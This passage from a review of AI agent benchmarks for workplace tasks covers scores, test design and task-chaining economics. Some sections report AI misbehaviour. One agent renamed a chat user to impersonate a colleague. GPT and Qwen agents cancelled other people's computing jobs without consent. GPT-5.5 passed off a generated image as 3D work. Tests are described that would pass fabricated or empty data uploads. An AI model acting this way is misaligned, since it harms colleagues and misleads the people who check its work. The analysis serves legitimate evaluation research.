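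Each of these can go wrong while the others go well. The engineer may give the right installation time, but the account manager and the specialist may each assume that the other has added the wall mounts. A clear question is enough to get an answer from the engineer, but not to get a discount from a finance director with a good reason to refuse. GDPval leaves out communication between people, so the evidence on this comes from other tests.

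### TheAgentCompany's simulated staff

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) was an early attempt to include colleagues in a benchmark. It simulates a software firm with a code repository, shared files, a project planner and a chat program, and gives an agent employed there 175 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the other employees, answering the agent's chat messages in character using a profile of each employee's name, role, responsibilities and projects.

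In one task, the agent fills in a tax form with 16 questions and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous ones. Contacting him earns three of the task's eight points. In another, a department's equipment requests exceed its budget, and the agent has to persuade a colleague to ask for less.

An agent's partial score is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. An agent with four of eight points scores 25%.

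Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24.0% of the tasks. In a later revision of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3% of the tasks with an average partial score of 39.3%. Xu and colleagues had people carry out every task to make sure it was possible but didn't record how well they did, so there is no human score for comparison.

Some failures were social. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, but the agent ended the task without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat program, so it gave a different user that person's name.

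Xu and colleagues conclude from the low scores on chat tasks that models lack communication skills, but their figures for the two best models don't support this well. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 23 of the 79 tasks that used chat (29%) and 30 of the other 96 (31%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 29% of the chat tasks and 24% of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro had far more trouble with ownCloud, the firm's file-sharing and office software, completing 13% of the tasks that used it and 42% of those that didn't. Chat is also a loose measure of teamwork, since only 41 tasks involved a simulated colleague and some of the others just required the agent to post a message.

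Good figures for newer models are scarce. In May 2026, *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) still gave 24–30% as the best completion rate. Pu and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and found that only 7 of 33 ownCloud tasks had any full success in three attempts. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, a third-party listing, ranked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first in October 2026 with 52.4%, but it covers only nine models and doesn't show how the score was obtained. The 30.3% is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

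*WorkWorlds* (2026) also criticises TheAgentCompany's design because each task creates or resets its own environment and the firm has no history of past operations. In a real firm, a finance director may refuse a discount in April because they approved one in March.

### Agents that share work or compete for resources

A low score on a task with colleagues may come from the difficulty of the task rather than from working with others. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separates the two explanations with a paired test. It splits the information for a problem into two partial views, then gives both views to one agent or one view to each of two agents. A single agent with both views kept 93–99% of its score on the undivided problem. When two copies of the same model had to combine the views by talking to each other, the further loss was three to ten times larger than the loss from splitting the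 information, for all eleven models. Most of the difficulty therefore came from working together, not from the reasoning. A change to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss, so it wasn't a fixed limit of the models.

Adding agents can lower the success rate. In *CooperBench* (2026), two programming agents did worse together than one agent with the same workload. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

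In those tests the agents work toward the same result. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different person to serve and made the agents share a scarce resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 agents, each serving a different researcher, share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four agents try to get their code changes merged before a release deadline. In a third, agents for urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, where a new appointment means moving someone else's. *Worse Together* compares each team with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone.

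| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, facts in one call | Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Clinic, facts over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Clinic, facts in one call | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% |
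| Clinic, facts over several calls | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |

The first three rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic rows give the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing theirs.

The two teams in the clinic test had different problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's team did almost as well as its coordinator when each patient gave all the facts in one call, but much worse when the facts arrived over several calls, so its agents probably struggled to put the information together. Claude Opus 5's team trailed its coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both conditions. When the facts were spread over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of the cases the team missed. Its agents often booked the patient for a later day because they wouldn't displace a routine appointment.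 They succeeded more often when they couldn't message each other, at 81.0% compared with 69.5% on the same runs.

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher. A group score can therefore reward behaviour that colleagues would resent, much as an account manager could raise the company's sales by quietly taking the only engineer off someone else's installation.

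Extra instructions fixed much of this. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information that came from someone else, such as a relative, and to book before ending the call. Claude Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. Its coordinator scored 84.3%, but apparently without the extra instructions, so the comparison favours the team. The improvement suggests that these models could work together much better in an office with clear procedures, but somebody would first have to notice what was going wrong and write the procedures, as the researchers did.

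*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a step like the finance director's approval. Its simulated company has eleven agents in six departments, and each agent can use only the tools for its own role. In 100 of the 300 tasks, finance, legal or procurement agents decide on requests, and must cite the right rule and flag any missing information. In the other 200, agents from different departments update the company's records together. Many models could carry out the steps within a single department, but they succeeded markedly less often when they had to delegate work through several departments.

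The answers to the approval tasks come from a program that applies 290 written rules. A real finance director also has discretion and might waive a rule for an important hospital. In the tasks that update records, the original instruction contains every value the agents need, so they have to pass these values on accurately but never have to find out something that only a colleague knows.

### How well a model can play a colleague

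Xu et al. examined the 41 tasks with simulated colleagues in an early version of TheAgentCompany and found only one run in which an unclear role description had caused a problem. This is good evidence that the model simulating the colleagues followed its assigned roles, but it doesn't show that a real finance director would have given the same replies.

The best comparisons with real people involve customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing customers on the same 165 tasks. The models varied less than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

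In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shoppers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the shopper. Subtracting a fixed amount from simulated scores would therefore not correct them.

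Colleagues differ from customers in ways these studies don't cover. The service engineer may be too busy to reply before the quote is due, or may mistakenly give the installation time for last year's monitor. A test could include both problems. For example, the simulated engineer could give an outdated figure that a file contradicts, and the researchers could compare the results with those from runs where the engineer gives the right figure. That would show whether an agent checks what colleagues tell it. To predict how the agent would do in a particular office, the researchers would also need to know how often that office's engineers are late or wrong.

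Opposition is harder to simulate because people often hide their reasons. *Trilemma* (2026) simulates some of this with agents that act for employees who disagree about who should take which task. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, are avoiding a third, Bob. In one run, Bob's agent worked out that Carol could do a task but was choosing not to claim it. The agent never accused her and asked another colleague to decide. Whether this was tactful or too timid depends on how these people have treated each other before, and invented employees have little such history.

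Real colleagues can also help more than simulated ones. An engineer who knows the hospital might mention, unasked, that the new ward has too few power sockets, while a simulated engineer has little information beyond its profile.

### What the next person needs from the work

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that work is complete only when the next person can inspect and use it. A reviewer can't verify even an accurate figure without its source. The next person may also read the same words differently. An order desk might take "delivery in May" to mean that the boxes arrive that month, while the hospital takes it to mean that the monitors are working by then.

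They propose that every benchmark publish a record with four fields. The table shows the completed record for one of GDPval's public tasks, in which the model acts as a federal grant manager and creates a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is.

| Field | What it records | GDPval's grant-management task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work the task stands for | Design, because the model specifies a tool for others to use |
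| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | The role of grant manager, with no files; the prompt names the federal grant rules |
| Required work product | What the work must leave for the next person or system | A risk assessment tool for grant reviews |
| Evaluated result | The part of that product which the grading checks | Experts compare the tool with a human's; a 54-point public rubric covers such things as format, topics and citations |

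Someone would have to sign off the tool and archive it before an agency could rely on it, but GDPval's grading checks neither step. Hua and colleagues decide whether such an omission is a fault by asking where the requirement comes from. If it appears in the task materials or the benchmark's own claims, the omission is an evaluation gap, and the benchmark's makers should add the check or claim less. If it comes only from an outsider's knowledge of how the work usually continues, the omission is a scope boundary, and the score is still valid for what the benchmark claims to measure.

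Sign-off and archiving are outside the task's scope, because neither the task nor OpenAI's claims mention them. A good score supports the claim that a model can draft the tool well, but not that it can run a grant review. The task's public rubric does have evaluation gaps. The prompt requires the tool to work for all types of applicant, but the rubric doesn't test this. The rubric also requires a yes-or-no question on every topic, although the prompt makes an exception for conflicts of interest. Experts who compare the whole tool with one made by a human might notice both problems.

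The same rule would apply to the hospital's discount. If the brief requires finance to approve any discount above 5% and the grader doesn't check for that approval, the test has an evaluation gap. If the brief doesn't mention approval, leaving it out of the test is a scope boundary, even though no account manager could skip it on the job.

An evaluation gap can also arise when a benchmark claims to test more than it grades. OfficeQA Pro claims to test reasoning grounded in an archive of US Treasury bulletins, but its grader checks only the final number. A model that memorised the number in training gets full marks without opening a bulletin.

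The rule leaves some room for judgment. OpenAI describes GDPval's tasks as realistic, and a strict reader could say that a realistic grant tool has to be ready for sign-off. When a second researcher filled in the record for GDPval and two other benchmarks, the two versions matched fully on 7 of the 12 fields and partly on the other 5. After the team clarified its definitions, a third researcher agreed fully with the resulting table on 10 fields.

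### Altered data that still passes the tests

Hua and colleagues also looked for evaluation gaps in APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark of software engineering tasks. In its Integration tasks, an agent has to connect business and cloud services, and programs grade the results. In one task, the agent has to write a script that uploads a file of users to a simulated cloud store. Six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and that a non-empty, correctly formatted file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded users with those in the original file.

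The researchers wrote three faulty scripts to show what this allows. One uploads five made-up users, another uploads only the first row, and the third scrambles every email address. All three passed all six tests. One added check, which compares the uploaded rows with the original file, fails the faulty scripts and passes the correct one.

They then read the tests for all 25 public Integration tasks. In 12 tasks, the tests check everything in the deliverable that should match the source data. In ten they check part of it, and in three they check none of it. In 13 of the 25 tasks, therefore, a deliverable could contain altered source data and still pass every test. In one of these, a script is supposed to archive customer support tickets. A version that uploads an empty table and reports zero tickets, without ever opening the ticket system, passes all 14 tests.

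The researchers confirmed the problem by running faulty scripts for two tasks and judged the others from the test code. Two of them classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25. A third later agreed on all 25, but the team had refined its definitions on those same tasks, so this is little evidence of how well the definitions would work on others.

The audit covers the tests, not the work that models submitted, so it shows that a model can pass with wrong data but not how often this happened. A model that follows the task's instructions will normally read the real file, so the scores may be only slightly too high. They are more likely to mislead if developers train models to pass tests like these, because the training would reward a script that uploads made-up users as much as one that uploads the real ones.

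The missing checks mostly affect long lists. Of the 13 tasks with gaps, 11 require a collection of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks require a single record or value. For a quote with 40 items, which is also a list, tests like these might confirm that the file opens, has the right columns and adds up correctly, even if half of the prices come from last year's sheet. The order desk could catch the error only if the quote named its price sheet and someone checked the prices against it.

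## What lower scores on other suites do and do not show

In February 2026, the top scores on three professional-task benchmarks were 74% for GDPval, 30% for APEX-Agents and 4% for the Remote Labor Index, according to Brand and Burnham. People often take figures like these to mean that self-contained tasks make models look more capable than they are, so scores fall as tests become more realistic. The order of the scores seems to fit this reading, since an agent in APEX-Agents has to find the right files among unrelated ones, and most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are jobs that clients paid for.

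The order has since changed. GDPval's most recent win-or-tie rate against human experts for a named model is still 74%. By November, the best APEX-Agents score was 84.2% on Mercor's leaderboard and 59.1% in Artificial Analysis' separate version, though Mercor had revised the tasks in the meantime. The best score on the Remote Labor Index is now 15.8%. By Mercor's figure, APEX-Agents, which has cluttered folders, now has a higher score than GDPval, which has tidy ones. A pass rate and a win-or-tie rate measure different things, so this doesn't show that clutter has stopped mattering, just as the lower APEX-Agents score in February didn't show that it mattered.

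The same model can score very differently across these suites. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, 23.0% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, lists that last result at a lower effort setting. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tests and how researchers ran them, rather than from differences between models.

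### Real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built the benchmark described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected 550 past projects from 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, paying an average of $41 per project, and added a few dozen from other sources. After filtering, 240 remained. Each has a brief, any input files, and the deliverable the professional produced.

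By the professionals' own reports, the projects took an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200). One of the longest public projects, at 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations showing their features, working from a few images.

A category of work was eligible only if one freelancer could do it remotely without talking to the client. The researchers also excluded open-ended contracts, work on a client's live services, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They dropped most legal work for privacy reasons, and anything graders couldn't view in a web browser. They left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and consists largely of video, 3D modelling, graphic design,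 audio, architecture and similar work.

Three graders compare the AI's deliverable for each project with the freelancer's. The AI's deliverable passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. This is close to GDPval's win-or-tie rate, but GDPval's experts ranked unlabelled files, and these graders knew which deliverable was the human's. These graders' training also covered common faults in AI work, which could make them stricter.

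The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but that means little when nearly everything fails, because two graders who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. More reassuringly, the researchers re-examined every pass, and when two of them regraded a sample of 50 projects, they found none that the graders had wrongly failed.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, with an automation rate of 2.5% (six of 240 projects). By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) had given the top score as 16.1%, as had The Decoder. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no results for newer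 models.

The testing conditions improved along with the models. In the original tests, the computer-use agents had a default limit of one hour per session, while the newer models had up to 24 hours per project. The newer models also had more than 30 professional applications, better scaffolds, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. So some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is due to the setup. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is better evidence of progress in the models, since both had the new setup, but their budgets differed. Claude Opus 4.8 had $50 per project and Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run, had $150.

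### Low scores with nothing missing

The Remote Labor Index results are hard to reconcile with the view that self-contained tasks explain high scores. Mazeika and colleagues required each brief and its files to contain all the information needed. The prompt included the instruction "Do not ask any questions", and each agent submitted its work once. GDPval has the same conditions, yet when the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent failed 97.5% of its projects.

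Many of the faults were not caused by missing context. In roughly 400 evaluations, graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. In one type of failure, the agent delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes, which access to the client's old emails wouldn't have fixed. Scores on the same projects also rose later without any change to the briefs.

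Still, the briefs may be less complete than they look. Mazeika and colleagues first tried marking the work against detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. One brief asks for Halloween adverts with "playful seasonal visuals", and a designer has to know from experience what a client would consider good enough. The original freelancers may also have learned more by talking to their clients. Some of their deliverables had features the brief didn't mention, and the researchers told graders to ignore those features. Unwritten standards could explain why some work failed for poor quality, but not the corrupted files or cut-off videos.

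### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger benchmark that also has complete instructions and low scores. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley built it with more than 250 industry experts, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks.

An accepted project had to involve the software that professionals would use, take an expert substantial time, and end in something that could be checked objectively. The last rule excludes the request "Design an RPG game with monsters" but allows a request to reproduce a particular existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. The rule therefore favours tasks with a more definite goal than many clients provide. A panel of experts also checks that each task comes with enough context before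 admitting it. The agent then works alone from the description and files, and submits once.

Programs do most of the grading. Often, a submission must meet a basic condition, such as a machine tool's path being free of collisions, before it can earn any marks for quality. The main results cover 152 public tasks in three slightly overlapping tiers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had the best overall result, with full marks on 24.0% of the tasks.

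| Tier | Tasks | Full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

A few other combinations of model and scaffold earned full marks on one of the 38 Last-Exam tasks, and the average across the mainstream combinations was below 1%. Sun and colleagues describe the Last-Exam tier as the hardest workflows, on which most agents score zero. If they chose tasks for this tier because agents scored poorly on them, the near-zero average is partly a result of that choice.

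They also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the professional software for the job. Any experienced person in the field would have this specialist knowledge, unlike knowledge of one company's files or customers. Some of the misunderstandings could still come from unclear instructions.

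### Other reasons why scores differ

Task length probably explains little of the low score on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on it stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took people longer. Current models can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. APEX-Agents tasks take people only an hour or two, but in February models still scored much lower on them than on GDPval. Longer tasks do give a model more opportunities to go wrong, and the 2025 models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks.

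Visual output seems to matter more. One project requires a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking image of the bathroom, but it had made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Most GDPval tasks end in documents or spreadsheets, which AI models handle better.

An AI judge could easily miss a fake like this. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human graders' pass rate on older models. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. APEX-Agents and GDPval-AA also use AI judges, though their errors may be smaller because text and spreadsheets are easier to inspect than 3D models.

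The pass mark also has a large effect on scores. To win a preference vote in GDPval, a deliverable only has to be better than one human's work, even if both have flaws. A test that requires full marks fails a deliverable for a single flaw. On the Near-Term tasks of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned an average score of 64.7% but got full marks on only 38.1% of the tasks.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work can give different impressions depending on the standard used. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the rubrics. Epoch's staff do these tasks regularly, and the models have to gather the context themselves, so a realistic suite can produce a fairly high score. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including two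 newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Test makers can also lower scores by choosing tasks that models fail. APEX-Agents allowed a task to be made harder after models succeeded at it, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out writing that AI already does well. Suppose the excluded writing jobs made up a tenth of a broader set and models succeeded at 60% of them. February's 4% would then have been 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4% = 9.6%. The tenth and the 60% are invented, but they show how much a small group of easier jobs can change a very low score.

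A poor scaffold can hide what a model can do. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 earned full marks on 20.4% of the tasks in the Cursor scaffold and 13.2% in Claude Code. Brand and Burnham point out that the computer-use scaffold in the early Remote Labor Index tests ran on Linux, so agents couldn't run Photoshop and had to use weaker alternatives.

Time limits have a similar effect if they stop an agent before it finishes. The one-hour default in those tests was short for projects that took people 29 hours on average, especially when a video or 3D scene needed rendering. Agents' Last Exam allows five hours, and only 3.8% of runs exceeded the limit, so time explains little of the low scores there.

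Safety filters can make a capable model fail a task by blocking its answer. Kan and colleagues said this lowered some scores on GDPx. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A refusal from Fable on a biology task would count as a failure even if the model could do the work. Approved testers could measure the effect by giving the same tasks to Mythos.

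### Suites with the same properties but different scores

The table compares seven suites by the properties that GDPval's medical equipment quote has. "Yes" means that most of the tasks have the property.

| Suite | Fully briefed | Materials supplied | One-shot | Done alone | Best score and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 74% wins or ties, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4%, February 2026; 15.8%, July 2026 |
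| Agents' Last Exam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24.0% with full marks, June 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Yes | Yes, among unrelated files | Yes | Yes | 30%, February 2026; 84.2% on revised tasks, November 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | Partly, some requirements are hidden in the files | Yes, among nearly 2,000 files | Yes | Yes | 3% with every check passed, June 2026 |
| UpBench | Yes | Yes | No, one round of expert comments | Yes | 51.2% after comments, 2025 |
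| TheAgentCompany | Partly, some tasks require questions | Partly, colleagues have some of the facts | Yes | No, in 41 of 175 tasks | About 30%, still the best figure cited in May 2026 |

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam have all four properties, but their latest scores range from 15.8% to 74%, and the two lower scores come from newer models. UpBench adds a round of comments and has a higher score than those two because its jobs are simple and the comments help. Even if the scores were exactly comparable, a reader couldn't work out the effect of any one property from this table, because the kind of work changes from row to row.

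### What a paired test can isolate

A paired test keeps the work the same. Researchers could have a model prepare the medical equipment quote twice, once from a tidy folder and once with the same files mixed in with the rest of a company archive. If the model, scaffold, time limit and grading also stay the same, none of them can explain a difference in the results.

For example, suppose a model tries 200 tasks both ways. It passes 80 both ways, 60 only with the tidy folder and 10 only with the archive, and it fails the other 50 both ways. Its scores are 70% and 45%, so the archive costs it (60 − 10)/200, or 25 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

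√(60 + 10 − (60 − 10)²/200) / 200,

or about 3.8 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the same two scores came from separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error would be about 4.8 points. More importantly, one set might simply be harder, and adding more tasks to both sets wouldn't fix that.

LHAW, AM-Bench and OpenAI's shortened briefs are paired tests, and models did worse with less information in all three. These tests are better evidence that missing context matters than any comparison between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is.

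Researchers would also need people to do both versions to tell whether models have a particular weakness here. If experts lost 20 points when they had to use the archive, the model's 25-point loss would be only five points larger than theirs.

A paired test also doesn't measure how often real work lacks the feature. Suppose a model scores *s* with complete information and *d* points lower without it. If a share *q* of real tasks lack complete information, the model's expected score on real tasks is *s* − *qd*. With *s* = 70% and *d* = 25 points, that is 68% if *q* is 8% and 55% if *q* is 60%. This assumes the tasks with incomplete information are otherwise like the rest.

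Changing one feature of a task at a time can miss how features work together. An unclear quote request or a client who doesn't reply may do little harm alone, but together they could easily lead to a wrong quote, because the account manager can't find out what the client meant. To measure this, researchers would have to test all four combinations of clear or unclear requests and clients who do or don't reply.

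The complete version must also be easy enough for the model to pass fairly often. A model that scores 4% can lose at most four points, so a paired test on the Remote Labor Index in February could hardly have detected the effect of removing information. Pu and colleagues avoided this problem in LHAW by starting with tasks that models could already do, but the effect may be larger or smaller on harder tasks. Researchers can also remove only information they know is there. They can delete a price sheet, but not an account manager's unspoken sense of what a buyer will accept. Nor can they compare two versions of a task that was never put into a benchmark.

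Adding something to the test can be more informative when scores are low. The Center for AI Safety could rerun the Remote Labor Index, letting agents ask questions and having the original freelancers answer them. If the automation rate rose well above that of a matching run without questions, some of the failures would be due to information missing from the briefs.

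## Whether high task scores mean a model can do the whole job

GPT-5.2 Pro equalled or beat human experts in 74% of its GDPval comparisons. Someone who takes this to mean that a model could soon do an account manager's whole job relies on four premises:

1. The job is a set of tasks.
2. The benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of that set.
3. A model that succeeds at the tidied version of a task would also succeed at the workplace version.
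4. Once a model can do every task, combining them takes no further work.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. For instance, a model might prepare excellent price quotes from a company's real archive and still do the job badly because it can't tell which clients are worth a quote.

### Is a job a set of tasks, and does the benchmark sample them fairly?

Economists have long worked with the first premise. Demirer, Horton and colleagues explain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) that standard models of automation treat production as a set of independent tasks and focus on how easily a machine can take over each one. The usual objection is that an account manager also sets priorities, keeps clients happy and answers for mistakes. A defender of the premise can reply that "decide which client to call first" is also a task and could be listed with "prepare a quote".

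That reply works for most of what people say is missing from task lists, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. If deciding what to work on is a task, a fair sample has to include it, and GDPval doesn't. Answering for mistakes is harder to treat as a task. A hospital that receives a wrong quote wants someone who can correct it and bear the cost, and a company might keep its account manager for that even if a model wrote every quote. Keeping the account manager for this reason wouldn't show any limit on what the model can do.

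The best defence of the second premise is that a sample doesn't have to be complete. GDPval's public tasks touch only 14% of the specific tasks in its occupations, but a model that does well in 44 occupations probably has general skills that carry over to untested work. But the tasks aren't a random sample, because benchmark makers favour clean tasks that they can grade quickly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this to searching under a streetlight.

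High scores across many occupations are good evidence that a model has the skills the tasks share, such as writing and working with spreadsheets. They provide little evidence about skills that task selection removed from every occupation, such as finding out what a client wants, and adding a forty-fifth occupation chosen by the same rules wouldn't change that.

### The human experts had the same brief

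Defenders of the third premise can point out that GDPval compares the model's work with a human expert's. A tidy folder makes the quote easier for both, so a tie still means that they did equally well under equal conditions. This defence doesn't apply to a benchmark that marks work against a rubric, because a simpler task raises the model's score and there is no human score to compare it with.

The models and the experts didn't work under quite equal conditions, though. In issue 429 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes OpenAI's statement that graders compared the models' work with deliverables "produced by task writers". These experts had written the briefs themselves, so they knew things that weren't in the files. This makes the models' results more impressive in one respect, but the graders saw only the request and the reference files, so they had little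 reason to reward the extra knowledge.

That knowledge would matter more in an office, where an account manager who knows about the hospital's late invoices will write a better quote than an equally skilled stranger. A tie in GDPval therefore shows that the model is about as good as an expert when background knowledge hardly matters. Their relative performance at work depends on how much each gains from the company's records and people, and a model with access to every old email could conceivably gain more than the expert.

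The scaffold may also lower models' scores. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI ran its own models on GDPval with web search and a code interpreter, and ran Claude through the ordinary claude.ai website. They think models might do better with scaffolds such as Codex or Claude Code. Patwardhan and colleagues found that o3 and GPT-5 improved with more reasoning effort. An employer with one recurring kind of task can tune the setup much further than a benchmark team that needs the same setup for 44 occupations. A better scaffold might well raise a 74% score, but it wouldn't give the model access to a payment record it isn't allowed to read.

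### Five linked steps

The fourth premise fails most clearly when tasks depend on each other. Suppose an order from the hospital takes five steps: establishing what the ward needs, choosing the monitors, pricing them, getting the discount approved, and handing the order over. A model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, the failures are independent, and nobody corrects anything. The whole order then succeeds

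0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33,

or 33% of the time. For the whole order to succeed 80% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, uses this kind of multiplication to model production processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. The theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, workers who make few mistakes end up working together, because careful work is worth most when everyone else's is careful too. Many jobs seem to be similarly vulnerable to a mistake in one task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who skips some of a recipe and a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

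The 33% assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody corrects the errors. If the same difficult fifth of orders causes every failure, 80% of orders succeed, but if each step fails on a different fifth, none do. If someone catches and fixes half of the errors at each step, each step succeeds 90% of the time and the whole order 59%. Offices catch many errors this way, and a model that checks its own work can catch some too. GDPval's 74% doesn't belong in the formula either, because a deliverable that loses its comparison may still be usable.

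Demirer, Horton and colleagues add retries. In their model, AI carries out several steps in a row and a person checks only the final output. If the check finds a fault, the AI starts again. With a checking time of *t* and success rates of *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the person spends an average of

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Checking only the finished five-step order, at 20 minutes per check, would take 20/0.33, or about 61 minutes over roughly three attempts. Checking every step separately and having it redone until it was right would take 5 × 20/0.8, or 125 minutes. So checking only the finished order can save time even when the chain fails two times in three.

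This requires a final check that finds every error and takes no longer than checking a single step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking could take more time as the chain gets longer, but they leave this out to keep the model simple. It could matter a lot for a quote, because the account manager may have to search through old emails again to find a missed discount. If the final check takes more than about 41 minutes, checking each step is quicker.

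The same model shows why a low score on one task doesn't mean that people will keep doing it. In one of the paper's examples, the middle step of three takes a person six units of time, and AI succeeds at it in only 30% of attempts. Considered alone, the step should stay with the person. But AI is very reliable at the steps on either side, and giving it all three takes 15.6 units on average, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whoever does it in less time.

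The order of the steps matters too. Another example has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When they alternate, the company does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 units. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do both before a single check, which lowers the total to about 24. A breadth score would be the same in both cases because it averages results regardless of order.

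Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for, and found that AI was more likely to carry out a step when it also carried out the neighbouring ones. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model work it out. The results were similar for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. This supports the theory, though neighbouring steps may also just suit AI for the same reasons.

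### When 40% of the hours become free

The second calculation assumes that the model's work is always right. Suppose it takes over tasks that fill 40% of an account manager's hours, and everything else takes as long as before. The output of a 40-hour week now takes 24 hours, so output per hour rises by a factor of 40/24, or 1.67. For a share *f* of the hours, the factor is

1 / (1 − *f*).

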